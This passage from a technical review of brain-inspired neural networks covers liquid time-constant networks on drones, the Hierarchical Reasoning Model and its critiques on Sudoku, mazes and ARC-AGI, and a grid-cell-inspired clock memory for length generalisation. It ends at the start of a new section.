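| CfC, 9 a second | 64% | 55% |
| LSTM, 3 a second | 72% | 12.5% |

With identical timing, the CfC was only slightly ahead of the LSTM in simulation but far ahead on the real drone. Training the CfC on irregularly spaced images added another 20 points in the real room. Quach and colleagues did not train the LSTM this way because it has no built-in way to use the time between images. They could have given it that time as an additional input, which would have been a fairer comparison.

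### Tests by other groups

No outside group appears to have repeated the 2023 flights, and the nearest independent evidence concerns other drone tasks. In *LiquidMPPI*, Nazarians, Karapetyan and Hakobyan (2026) used small networks to predict a drone's motion so that a separate controller could choose among thousands of possible commands. The networks had one recurrent layer and a simple output layer, without the worm-like wiring, and the CfC used a fixed time interval. Any benefit must therefore have come from the form of the liquid equations, not from the wiring or an ability to handle irregular timing.

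With eight units, the LTC, the CfC and a neural differential equation never crashed in 100 simulated flights along a demanding wave-shaped path, while the LSTM failed 99 times. The small liquid networks also predicted motion well when the commanded tilt reached 50 degrees, although the random commands used in training had stopped at 15. With 32 units, the LTC failed once and the other networks never failed. The neural differential equation had the lowest average cost among the trained networks at that size. With 64 units, the LSTM failed five times and the others once each. The larger networks also had ten times as much training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

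Nazarians and colleagues also flew a small real drone. The eight-unit CfC completed all five standard paths, while the LSTM completed only one. In simulation, however, a hand-written model of the drone's physics beat every trained network on the wave-shaped path, with an average position error of 16.7 centimetres against 18.5 for the eight-unit CfC. The liquid equations seem to help most when a network is very small and has little data, as is the case on board a drone.

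In *LNN-Fly*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a network of 32 CfC-type units to steer a drone around obstacles that it detected with a laser scanner. They trained it in a simplified simulator with irregular timing, and it then completed all 20 indoor flights at varying control rates. The rate at which each unit forgets, which sets its liquid time constant, depends on the current scan. It stayed low while the drone was passing a large obstacle and jumped once the obstacle was behind it. The flights did not test whether the network copes when its surroundings look different. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a comparison of liquid and ordinary recurrent networks, describes the results on unfamiliar surroundings as promising but still in need of stress tests in rapidly changing environments. It lists scaling liquid networks to very large datasets as an open problem.

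### From worm circuits to language models

Later designs vary in how much of the biology they include. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), one variant added more by letting a neuron's electrical capacitance, as well as its resistance, vary with its state, which reduced unwanted oscillations. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) includes less. It takes the gate with an input-dependent time constant out of the neuron model and uses it in an attention mechanism.

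The best-known descendants are the LFM2 language models from Liquid AI, a company that Hasani and several of the other researchers founded. They have between 350 million and 8.3 billion weights, and *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* calls them "liquid-inspired". Their layers are mainly short gated convolutions, with some standard attention layers. The models do not solve a neuron equation or use the worm's four-layer wiring. They keep the idea that the current input adjusts how a layer processes it, which is also true of attention and of the gates in an LSTM.

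## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: fast and slow loops on puzzles, mazes and arithmetic

Liquid networks vary the speed of single neurons, while the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) varies the speed of whole modules, pairing one that updates often with one that updates rarely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a version with 27 million weights, far fewer than language models usually have. It learned to solve very hard Sudokus, large mazes and abstract grid puzzles from about 1,000 examples of each. They credited its design, which they based on the way the brain works at several speeds at once. Other groups have since tested the model's components, and most of their results suggest that its success came from the training procedure instead.

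### Two modules at two speeds

Higher regions of the cortex combine information over longer periods than sensory regions do. Brain activity also has slow rhythms, such as theta waves at 4 to 8 cycles a second, and fast ones, such as gamma waves at 30 to 100. Wang and colleagues draw on this for the idea that slow regions give stable guidance to fast ones, while feedback between them refines a result over many rounds. They say their fast and slow modules are abstractions and do not correspond to particular rhythms. In their experiments the fast module made only two updates for each update of the slow one, whereas gamma waves are roughly 4 to 25 times as fast as theta waves.

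The network first turns each cell of a puzzle into a list of 512 numbers, which together form the input x. It keeps two further sets of numbers of the same size, a fast state z_L and a slow state z_H, and updates them by

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L).

Here f_L and f_H are two separate transformers with four layers each. The network runs the fast update twice and the slow update once, then repeats this sequence. These six updates pass the signal through 24 layers. A final layer then converts the slow state into an answer for every cell.

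The HRM updates its two states at different speeds so that it can keep computing for longer. An ordinary recurrent network tends to settle, after which further steps change almost nothing. In the HRM, the fast state settles towards a value that depends on the slow state, so when the slow state changes, the fast state has to start settling again.

Training a recurrent network normally means tracing each error back through every step that led to the answer, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues trace the error only through the last fast update and the last slow one. They consider this closer to how learning works in the brain, which probably does not replay its past activity in reverse. Their mathematical justification assumes that the network has reached a fixed point, a state that another update leaves unchanged.

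If a network has a single number z, a single weight w and the update z ← 0.5z + w, it settles at z = 2w, so raising w by 0.1 eventually raises z by 0.2. The shortcut counts only the last step, which contributes 0.1. Its estimate therefore has the right direction but half the true size, which is often good enough for training. The justification for the shortcut holds only if the network has settled.

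### The outer loop

A second loop repeats the six updates, which together make up one pass. After each pass, the training program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights. The next pass starts from the states the previous pass reached and is meant to improve on them. Over the maximum of 16 passes, a puzzle goes through 384 layers, although the network has only eight different ones.

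The network also learns when to stop. It uses the slow state to estimate the value of halting and of continuing, and training rewards it for halting with a correct answer. Wang and colleagues compare this to switching between quick, automatic thought and slow deliberation. The published program uses the halting rule only in training, where it saves time, and runs all 16 passes in tests. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, changed the program so that it could also stop early in tests, and found that running the maximum number of passes still gave the best accuracy.

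### Sudokus, mazes and coloured grids

Wang and colleagues collected Sudokus that are hard even for experienced players. A good solving program has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. The mazes are 30 by 30 cells, the shortest route is more than 110 steps long, and only that route counts as correct.

The third test was ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system infers new rules. Each task shows two or three pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and two attempts to produce the matching output. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

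With about 1,000 training examples, the HRM solved 55% of the Sudokus, 74.5% of the mazes, 40.3% of the public test tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 5% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A plain transformer of the same size that answered in one pass scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on the other three. Wang and colleagues also report near-perfect Sudoku accuracy, but for a version they trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

The Sudoku and maze tests are in-distribution. ARC-AGI looks like a stronger test because every task has its own rule, but how strong it is depends heavily on how the HRM learns these rules.

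### Where the ARC-AGI score came from

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark's official tests, tried the model on tasks that are not available online. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The foundation called 32% impressive for such a small model but did not regard 2% as meaningful progress. The drop from about 41% on the public tasks to 32% was larger than usual, but a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less.

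ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of the HRM. Part of this gap may exist because the HRM used more computation. Wang and colleagues' own transformer had scored 21%, about half the HRM's score, but it also lacked the outer loop, so their comparison changed two things at once.

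The outer loop had a much larger effect than the hierarchy. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. The benefit arises mostly in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but given only one at test time scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one.

In its usual setup, the HRM trains on 960 tasks, made up of 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks from ARC-AGI and 160 tasks from a related benchmark. Its training includes the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs but not the answers to their test grids. When ARC Prize trained it on those demonstration pairs alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on all 960 tasks. Most of its success therefore comes from learning each test task's rule during training, rather than from skills acquired on other tasks.

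The HRM must train on a new task's demonstrations because of the format of its input. A person sees the demonstration pairs and the test grid side by side, but the HRM receives one grid and an identifier for the task, which is linked to a list of numbers learned in training. If the grid contains a red square, the rule might be to turn it blue or to move it into a corner. The grid doesn't show which rule applies, so the network depends on the list for that identifier. A new task has no such list until the network has trained on its demonstrations. The run on the 100 hidden tasks took over nine hours because it included this training.

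The system in Rocha and colleagues' family example has the same limitation. It fits a list of numbers for each person, so it cannot infer anything about a new person. Supplying the demonstrations as part of the input would remove this limitation. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that this approach had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that identifiers did much better on the small ARC set.

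### One small network instead of two

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, argued that the biological account made the HRM harder to understand. Wang and colleagues had not removed the parts one by one, so readers couldn't tell which helped. The mathematical account also had problems, because the HRM applies its training shortcut after only four updates, and the states are still changing at that point in Wang and colleagues' own plots.

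Jolicoeur-Martineau described the two states more simply. The slow state is the network's current answer, which is why the output layer can decode the solution from it, and the fast state is a set of working notes. A network needs both to improve an answer, and explaining them doesn't require a theory of brain rhythms.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network that updates its notes six times and then its answer once. It can do both jobs because its input includes the puzzle only when it is updating the notes. The network runs this cycle three times in each pass, and training traces errors back through all of the last cycle. With 7 million weights, it scored 85.3% on the mazes, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of the HRM on all three. A system built around the general-purpose model Grok 4 had already scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

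The TRM in this table combines information from different cells with a simple layer instead of attention. This change raised its Sudoku score from 74.7% but reduced its maze score to zero.

| Version | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4 |
| Separate notes for each of the six updates | 77.6 |
| One state for both notes and answer | 71.9 |
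| Errors traced through the last two updates only | 56.5 |
| HRM | 55.0 |

The TRM was hardly better than the HRM when trained with the HRM's shortcut. Giving the TRM a separate network for each job, as the HRM does, made it worse.

The evidence for the HRM's two states is weaker than the row with a single state might suggest. The model in *Random Recursive Models* (2026) passes one state through two layers, reused in random order. It solved 87.2% of the Sudokus, compared with 87.6% for a retrained TRM with the same number of weights and the same total depth. Ge and colleagues removed the slow module from the HRM and doubled the depth of the fast one. Sudoku accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21.

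The TRM kept the puzzle identifiers. When Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced them with a blank or random identifier, accuracy on 400 tasks fell from 40% to zero. They also tested the effect of voting, in which the model solves 1,000 rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each grid and submits the most common answer. With a single attempt at the original grid, it scored 29.25%. Accuracy had already reached 38.25% after the first recursion step, close to the final 40.5%, so in this test the repeated loops contributed little once the model was trained.

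### What the two states do

Wang and colleagues also argued for a link with the brain by measuring the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions each state's activity varies in. If activity varies equally in three directions, the ratio is 3. In the HRM, it was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one. In the mouse cortex, it also rises from sensory areas to higher ones. An untrained HRM had nearly equal values for both states, so the difference came from training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. Many systems could develop activity that varies in more directions in the part that holds the answer.

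Rodrigues and Kang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* by altering the states. On Sudoku, setting the slow state to zero in the last pass lowered the share of correct cells by 26 percentage points, while setting the fast state to zero in any one pass they tested lowered it by at most one point. Inserting the slow state from a different puzzle shifted the answer towards that puzzle's answer. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's view that the slow state holds the answer.

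On mazes the roles changed. Inserting the fast state from another maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, while inserting the slow state from another maze had little effect until the last pass. The fast state apparently held the route. The roles of the two states therefore depend on the task, and the idea of a slow planner directing a fast worker does not describe the model in general.

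Rodrigues and Kang also trained recurrent transformers with a single state on the same Sudokus. The best one solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles, slightly more than the HRM, whereas a transformer that made only one pass solved at most 0.4%. The 51.4% figure is uncertain because the network's score moved between 25% and 51% during training and they reported the best result. But even 25% is far above the one-pass transformer's score, so repetition is essential to solving these puzzles, even without a hierarchy.

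### Easier and larger Sudokus

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that the HRM sometimes fails to complete an almost finished Sudoku, which a person who can solve very hard ones could do. On puzzles with only a row or a single cell missing, it reached and kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. In some cases it found the solution and then changed it in later passes, and in others it never found it. This is an unusual failure of OOD generalisation, because the model was trained only on hard puzzles and failed on easier ones.

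Ren and Liu attribute the failures on simple puzzles to the training procedure. Every pass trains the network to go from a very hard puzzle straight to the full solution, so it gets little practice with nearly finished grids. Adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55% to 59.9%.

They also followed the error on individual puzzles from pass to pass. On a single puzzle, it usually stays level for many passes and then drops to zero at once, or never does. Averaged over many puzzles, it falls smoothly, which looks like gradual reasoning. The state often gets stuck at a false fixed point, an incorrect grid with few broken rules, from which every small change seems to make things worse. Ren and Liu conclude that the HRM is guessing, and that more guesses should help. They had the model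 solve each puzzle nine more times with the digits relabelled, and took a vote over the answers. They also used a vote to combine the answers of ten versions of the model saved at different points in training. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9% without any change to the design.

Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as refining a solution step by step. Their evidence for steady progress is mostly an average over hundreds of puzzles, which can look smooth even if progress on each puzzle comes in sudden jumps at different times. The two accounts therefore conflict less than their wording suggests.

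Generalising to grids of a different size is harder. The HRM and TRM learn a separate list of numbers for each digit, so after training on 9 by 9 puzzles they have no list for seven of the symbols in a 16 by 16 grid. They also have to learn from thousands of shuffled copies that the digits are interchangeable. The model in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) has this interchangeability built in, a useful structure that comes from the rules of Sudoku and not from the brain. It gives all symbols the same starting code and compares them with one another in an extra attention step. After training only on 9 by 9 puzzles, it generalised to 4 by 4, 16 by 16 and 25 by 25 grids, which earlier models of this family could not do.

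### Arithmetic and the Game of Life

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest tests of extrapolation in this family of models, in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. They used the same data and scoring to compare the HRM, the TRM, the related URM, a one-pass transformer and a new model of their own with 13.6 million weights.

In the arithmetic task, the network is given three to eight numbers from 1 to 9 and the final result, and has to fill in the missing operators (plus, minus, times or divided by). Each operator comes after the numbers it applies to, so "3 4 ? 5 ?" with the result 17 has the solution 3 × 4 + 5. With eight numbers there are seven gaps and 16,384 ways to fill them, so the task is closer to a search than to ordinary calculation.

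Results ranged from 0 to 101 in training and from 102 to 201 in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The combinations of numbers were new in both tests. The longest input has 19 symbols and the expression takes up 15 of them, so the network probably receives the result digit by digit. If so, every digit appeared in training, but the only three-digit results in training were 100 and 101.

The other task is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Given a number of steps and a starting pattern on a grid of up to 17 by 17 cells, the network must produce the pattern after that many steps. The OOD tests either ran a pattern 1, 2, 3 or 10 steps further than it had run in training, or used starting patterns the network had never seen.

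| Test (% correct) | One-pass transformer | HRM | TRM | URM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, results 0–101 | 78.5 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Arithmetic, results 102–201 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 71.2 |
| Game of Life, familiar range | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Game of Life, OOD average | 7.5 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 55.3 | 65.8 |
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 |

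On arithmetic, the HRM lost 78 points outside the training range and ended only six points ahead of the one-pass transformer. It did worse than that transformer on both Game of Life tests. Its design gives it no general ability to extrapolate.

The new model's Game of Life score hardly changed outside the training range, but the model may not have learned to apply the rule one step at a time. If it had, it should need more passes for longer sequences. In one run that Shakhvalieva and colleagues examined closely, accuracy peaked after three to five passes and then stayed level, and patterns ten steps beyond the training range were no harder than familiar ones. The model also got about a third of the patterns wrong inside the training range.

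### The same network with different training

The new model keeps a fast and a slow state but uses one set of weights for both. To test whether separate modules would help, Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained versions with shared and separate weights, keeping the total number of weights the same. The shared version did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, the separate version did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, and the two performed almost identically on arithmetic.

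They then changed only how far back training traces errors. Each pass of their model has four slow cycles with two fast updates in each. They trained eight copies on arithmetic with the same data, starting weights and design. The copies differed in how many of the last slow cycles the error signal passed through, and how many fast updates within each of those cycles. The table gives each copy's accuracy at the end of training.

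| Slow cycles traced | One fast update, results 0–101 | One fast update, results 102–201 | Two fast updates, results 0–101 | Two fast updates, results 102–201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 13.9 | 98.1 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 99.5 | 7.9 | 96.3 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 99.6 | 8.8 | 95.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 99.3 | 65.5 | 89.1 | 59.9 |

All eight networks compute their answers in the same way, yet their OOD accuracy ranges from 8% to 71%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues emphasise the comparison between a network with three slow cycles of one fast update each and a network with two slow cycles of two fast updates each. Both trace errors through six updates, but the second reached 71.2%, while the first peaked at 17.9% during training and had fallen to 8.8% by the end. Accuracy inside the training range does not predict these results, since the network with the highest score there, 99.6%, was among the worst outside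 it.

The top-left setting, with one slow cycle and one fast update, is the HRM's own shortcut. With this setting, the new model scores 13.9% on the larger results, almost the same as the HRM's 13.8%. The new model's advantage on this test therefore seems to come from training, though other differences between the two models could be cancelling out.

Each setting was run only once, and the pattern is erratic. With one fast update, going from three slow cycles to four raises OOD accuracy from 8.8% to 65.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an intermediate distance works best. Repeated runs might change how the settings rank. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also chose the setting that did best on the OOD problems and then reported its score on those same problems, while the HRM, TRM and URM kept their published training settings. The reported lead over the TRM, 71.2% to 36.2%, is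 therefore probably too large.

A result on the Game of Life supports the same conclusion. Each weight update used 8,192 examples. OOD accuracy was 63.2% when the computer processed them all at once, but fell to 37.7% when it processed them in four parts and added up the results, a common way to save memory.

None of these models is a general problem solver. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained one network of 27.3 million weights on arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and the Game of Life together. It scored 28% on arithmetic, under 0.1% on the Game of Life and zero on Sudoku and mazes, although they stopped the run early. All eight networks in their arithmetic experiments had both a fast state and a slow one, and the groups that used only one state tested their models mainly on Sudoku, so it is still unknown whether a single-state network would extrapolate as well on arithmetic.

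## A memory made of cycles, tested on addition and long strings

The recursive models worked on inputs of nearly fixed size, but a rule such as addition applies to inputs of any length. Applying a rule learned on short inputs to longer ones is called length generalisation. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) built a standard test for it in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained networks on fifteen tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500.

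Every task has a simple, exact rule. In parity, the network must say whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In reversal, 100111 becomes 111001. In binary addition, with the lowest bit written first, 11101+1 becomes 00011 (23 + 1 = 24). Delétang and colleagues grouped the tasks by the kind of memory a program needs to solve them, following Noam Chomsky's 1956 classification of grammars. Parity needs one bit of memory, however long the string. Reversal needs a stack, from which a program can take only the top item. Duplicating a string or adding two numbers needs something like a tape, on which a program can go back to any earlier symbol.

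LSTMs solved the four tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, plus a sorting task. They scored between 53% and 68% on the other ten, and guessing would score 50% on most of those. Transformers solved only two tasks. Delétang and colleagues also connected a simple recurrent network to a tape that it could write on and move along. This network scored at least 90%, their threshold for success, on eleven tasks, including 100% on binary addition. Each score comes from the best of ten networks, because the aim was to find out whether a design could learn the rule at all.

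### Reading a position or reading a match

He and Wu, of Peking University, proposed an explanation for these failures and a memory that avoids them, modelled on grid cells and the hippocampus.

The researchers start with two ways to reverse a string. A network can store each symbol under its position number, then look up position 40, position 39 and so on. If it trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, it has no experience with position 41. The network can instead keep a counter that goes up by one for each input symbol and down by one for each symbol of the answer. At each step of the answer, it looks up what it stored when the counter last had its current value. The counter still grows with the string, but the network only needs to know whether two counter values are the same, which is a yes-or-no question at any length.

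He and Wu call a quantity a coordinate if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, as positions, counts and elapsed times do. A coincidence is a fact about whether two things agree, such as two symbols or two counter values.

One part of their first theorem shows that training data cannot determine the rule for a network whose answers depend on a coordinate. If such a network is correct up to length 40, and we change its answers only where the coordinate has a value that never occurred up to that length, the altered network still fits all the training data but answers differently on some longer string. The cubic rule that fitted 4, 8 and 11 on the clock face raised the same problem.

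The other part concerns a network whose decisions depend only on coincidences, the current symbol, and a finite set of internal states and stored records. Such a network can be in only finitely many situations. Reversing a string of bits with the counter involves eight, which differ in whether the network is reading or answering, which symbol has arrived and which it has retrieved. If six actions were possible in each situation, there would be 6⁸ possible rules, about 1.7 million. Every wrong rule fails on some finite string, so there is a length N by which all of them have failed at least once. A network of this kind that is correct on every string up to length N is therefore correct on every string its memory can hold.

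The theorem is hard to apply in practice. It requires correct answers on every string up to N, while training uses only a sample, and N can be very large. He and Wu prove that N grows with the number of spare internal states in the network. The theorem also does not imply that every network that reads a coordinate will fail. A ReLU network that receives a number as a single quantity reads a coordinate, but it can still extrapolate a straight line because its inductive bias suits that rule.

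### Rings, records and a controller

He and Wu's machine has three counters, which they call clocks. Each clock has five rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions, and a step forward moves all five at once. No two of these numbers share a factor, so the combination of positions first repeats after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps, although the rings have only 28 positions in total. Rings with 4 and 6 positions would repeat after 12 steps instead of 24, because both numbers are divisible by 2.

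A controller, a recurrent network of 256 units, operates the clocks. At each step it can move a clock by up to two positions in either direction or reset it to zero. The machine then searches its memory for the latest record stored when the clock was at its current position. It can also compare one clock with another, or look one or two positions ahead. The controller receives the current symbol, the retrieved records, and a signal for whether each search found anything, but never the clocks' positions. It then gives its output and stores a new record of 16 numbers.

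He and Wu identify the rings with the modules of grid cells. In their account, a place cell is a coincidence detector that fires when all the rings are in the positions they held when the cell was first recruited. They assign the storage of records to the hippocampus and the role of controller to the prefrontal cortex. This separation is similar to the one in the ESBN, whose controller never received the images. He and Wu's controller does receive what the machine stored, but not where it stored it, whereas the networks that solved analogies with a grid code received the code itself.

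The clocks, search and storage are hand-built. Training adjusts the controller, which has to learn how to move the clocks, what to put in each record and which records a search may return.

### Reversing a word by hand

A clock with rings of 3 and 4 positions can show how reversal works. The clock moves one step for each letter of STOP, and the machine stores each letter with the positions of the two rings. To reverse the word, it looks up the letter stored with the current positions, moves the clock back one step and repeats.

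| Step | Ring of 3 | Ring of 4 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input S | 1 | 1 | stores S |
| Input T | 2 | 2 | stores T |
| Input O | 0 | 3 | stores O |
| Input P | 1 | 0 | stores P |
| First answer | 1 | 0 | finds P |
| Second answer | 0 | 3 | finds O |
| Third answer | 2 | 2 | finds T |
| Fourth answer | 1 | 1 | finds S |

The ring of 3 would not be enough alone, because it stands at 1 for both S and P.

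The two rings together have 12 combinations, so the thirteenth letter of a longer string arrives when they stand at 1 and 1 again, as they did for the first. When the machine reaches the last answer and searches for the first letter, it finds the thirteenth, which is more recent. With 24 letters, the machine gets the first twelve answers right, then repeats them instead of giving the first half of the string.

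If the string consists of random bits, a wrong record still holds the right bit half the time. For a clock with L combinations and a string of n > L symbols, the expected accuracy is

(L + ½(n − L)) / n.

With L = 12 and n = 24, the formula gives 75%. He and Wu tested it by replacing the rings of their trained reversal machines with others, without further training. Beyond the range of the clock, the measured accuracy differed from the formula's prediction by 0.27 percentage points on average. Theories of neural networks rarely predict where a network's errors will start and how many there will be.

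### Fifteen tasks at lengths up to 500

He and Wu trained three machines on each of the fifteen tasks, with strings of up to 40 symbols, and restarted training up to five times if a machine did not fit. They counted a machine as fitting if it got at least 99% of the symbols right on new strings of 31 to 40, and as extrapolating if it averaged at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. Of the 30 machines that fitted, 27 extrapolated. They also trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data, with up to three attempts each. Of the 19 LSTMs that fitted, 12 extrapolated, and of the 19 transformers that fitted, none did. One kind of transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error, but its accuracy had fallen to chance by length 50.

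The table gives the percentage of correct symbols at lengths 41 to 500 for some of the tasks. The LSTM and tape-network scores are the best of 30 runs by Delétang and colleagues. The transformer scores, from a follow-up study, are the best among eleven ways of marking positions. He and Wu's scores are averages over three machines, which is a stricter measure than taking the best. Guessing gives 50%, or 20% on bracketed arithmetic and sorting.

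| Task | LSTM | Transformer | Tape network | He and Wu's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 52.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversal | 60.9 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stack manipulation | 59.1 | 77.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Duplication | 57.6 | 75.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Odd positions first | 55.6 | 69.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Binary addition | 55.5 | 64.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Bracketed arithmetic | 59.2 | 34.9 | 95.4 | 27.0 |
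| Sorting | 99.3 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 58.9 |
| Binary multiplication | 53.1 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 53.9 |

The machine solved nine of the fifteen tasks. On five of these, listed in the table from reversal to binary addition, no LSTM or transformer reached 99%. The transformer scored 95.1% on reversal, which would have passed the 90% mark that Delétang and colleagues used. However, its training method gave it position numbers up to 2,048, so no test position was new to it.

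The tape network, which has no connection to neuroscience, also solved all five tasks, helped by its ability to move its tape by the length of the input in a single jump. Even so, it is fair to conclude from the table that these tasks need an external memory. He and Wu make the same point, describing a tape as a clock whose positions hold records.

No machine fitted bracketed arithmetic, equation solving, sorting, multiplication or square roots. He and Wu had predicted failure on the last three because they knew of no procedure for them that works with three clocks and a fixed number of searches per step. Their own procedure for sorting five kinds of symbol needs four clocks. When they added a fourth, one machine in three learned to sort without error. Their handwritten multiplication procedure, given extra steps to compute before answering, was correct on every test up to length 100, but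 no machine learned it.

The failures on bracketed arithmetic and equation solving are more informative. He and Wu had written controllers by hand that solve both tasks exactly with one clock, so the machine can carry out the procedure, but training did not find it. They write that no network solves these tasks, which is true by their 99% threshold, but by the original benchmark's threshold, networks with a stack or a tape solve bracketed arithmetic, scoring 96.1% and 95.4% respectively.

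One of the three machines trained to track a position around a circle of five places fitted the training lengths, but its accuracy fell from 95.6% at lengths just above 40 to 50.1% near 500. This was also surprising, because a plain recurrent network with no external memory solves the task.

### A million symbols from five, and a wrong rule for addition

He and Wu trained three machines to reverse strings of at most five symbols, then swapped the rings for larger ones of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, which together repeat after 1,062,347 steps. All three machines reversed a string of a million symbols without an error.

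The result follows from the design. Strings of two symbols already put the controller in all eight situations that arise in reversal, and it receives no input that depends on length, so it meets nothing new in a string of a million symbols. But training still had to make the controller use the clock, which did not happen automatically. Machines trained on strings of up to three symbols had also met every situation, yet they scored between 50.7% and 98.2% at lengths 41 to 500. A controller with 256 units can remember three symbols without the clock, a method that fails on long strings.

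Addition shows the same danger more clearly. In He and Wu's hand-written procedure, the last new situation arises at an input length of nine symbols, counting the plus sign. Machines trained on inputs of up to ten symbols added correctly at those lengths, but never got a whole sum right when adding two 100-bit numbers. They made errors in 4% to 11% of the four lowest bits and in 37% to 49% of the bits beyond the twentieth, where guessing would give 50%. These machines were using the clocks, since they failed even on short sums when He and Wu switched off the memory. They had learned a different rule that agrees with addition on short sums.

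He and Wu compare this to "quus", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which equals ordinary addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Examples with only small numbers fit both operations. Longer training examples mostly removed the problem. Machines trained on up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2% of the 100-bit sums completely right. Those trained on up to 40 ranged from 70.7% to 100%, so some small errors remained even in the main experiment. Even when 99.4% of symbols are correct, many long sums can be wrong, because one wrong bit makes the whole sum wrong.

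### What the rings contribute

Several ablations show which parts of the machine matter. In one, He and Wu made the clocks and the matching graded, so that each clock held a blend of positions and each search returned a weighted average of near matches, as attention does in a transformer. All 15 machines still fitted the training lengths. At length 500, the machines for the four tasks that need the memory fell to between 48% and 71%, while modular arithmetic, which doesn't need it, was unaffected. He and Wu explain that a graded match reveals how far apart two positions are, and that distance is a coordinate. The experiment changed the clocks' moves and the matching together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

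In another test, He and Wu gave the controller the number of the current step as an extra input. Machines for reversal, duplication and stack manipulation learned to ignore it and remained exact. Machines for modular arithmetic used it, and their accuracy at length 500 fell from nearly 100% to between 29% and 67%. He and Wu could detect this reliance using only short strings, by adding a constant to the step number and counting how many answers changed. Machines that had ignored the number gave the same answers, while the modular arithmetic machines changed a third or more of theirs. Other researchers could use this check on any network that receives a position or a count.

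The most important comparison for the biological claim replaced the rings with ordinary counters that never repeat. Within the range of the rings, both versions gave identical outputs on all 2,562 test inputs. Beyond that range, the ordinary counters did better. On a string of a million symbols, one reversal machine searched back further than even the large rings could represent, and it made 346 errors with those rings but none with ordinary counters.

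For a computer, then, the generalisation comes from hiding the position from the controller, not from the periodic code. The rings are a compact way to store a position in few neurons. Hiding the position is an idea much older than the discovery of grid cells. Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation uses a fixed table of rules that depend on the symbol under the machine's head and never on where the head is. For their own machine with unlimited clocks, He and Wu prove that it can compute exactly what multi-tape Turing machines can compute in one step per input symbol.

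They also ran the trained controllers on a simulation in which rings of neurons held the clock positions as bumps of activity. The outputs matched on all 1,920 test inputs. This shows that neurons could run such a machine, but it doesn't show that the entorhinal cortex does. The theory makes the testable prediction that exact memory for sequences should fail where the combined pattern of the grid modules repeats. He and Wu also say that their account would be wrong if place cells replayed a past route while grid-cell activity stayed the same.

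The comparisons used LSTMs with 256 units and transformers with five narrow layers, so they provide little evidence about large models. The machine handled only formal tasks with a handful of symbols. Its designers also gave it a memory that suits those tasks, which is the objection Rocha and colleagues raise against exact designs in general.

### Units that add and multiply

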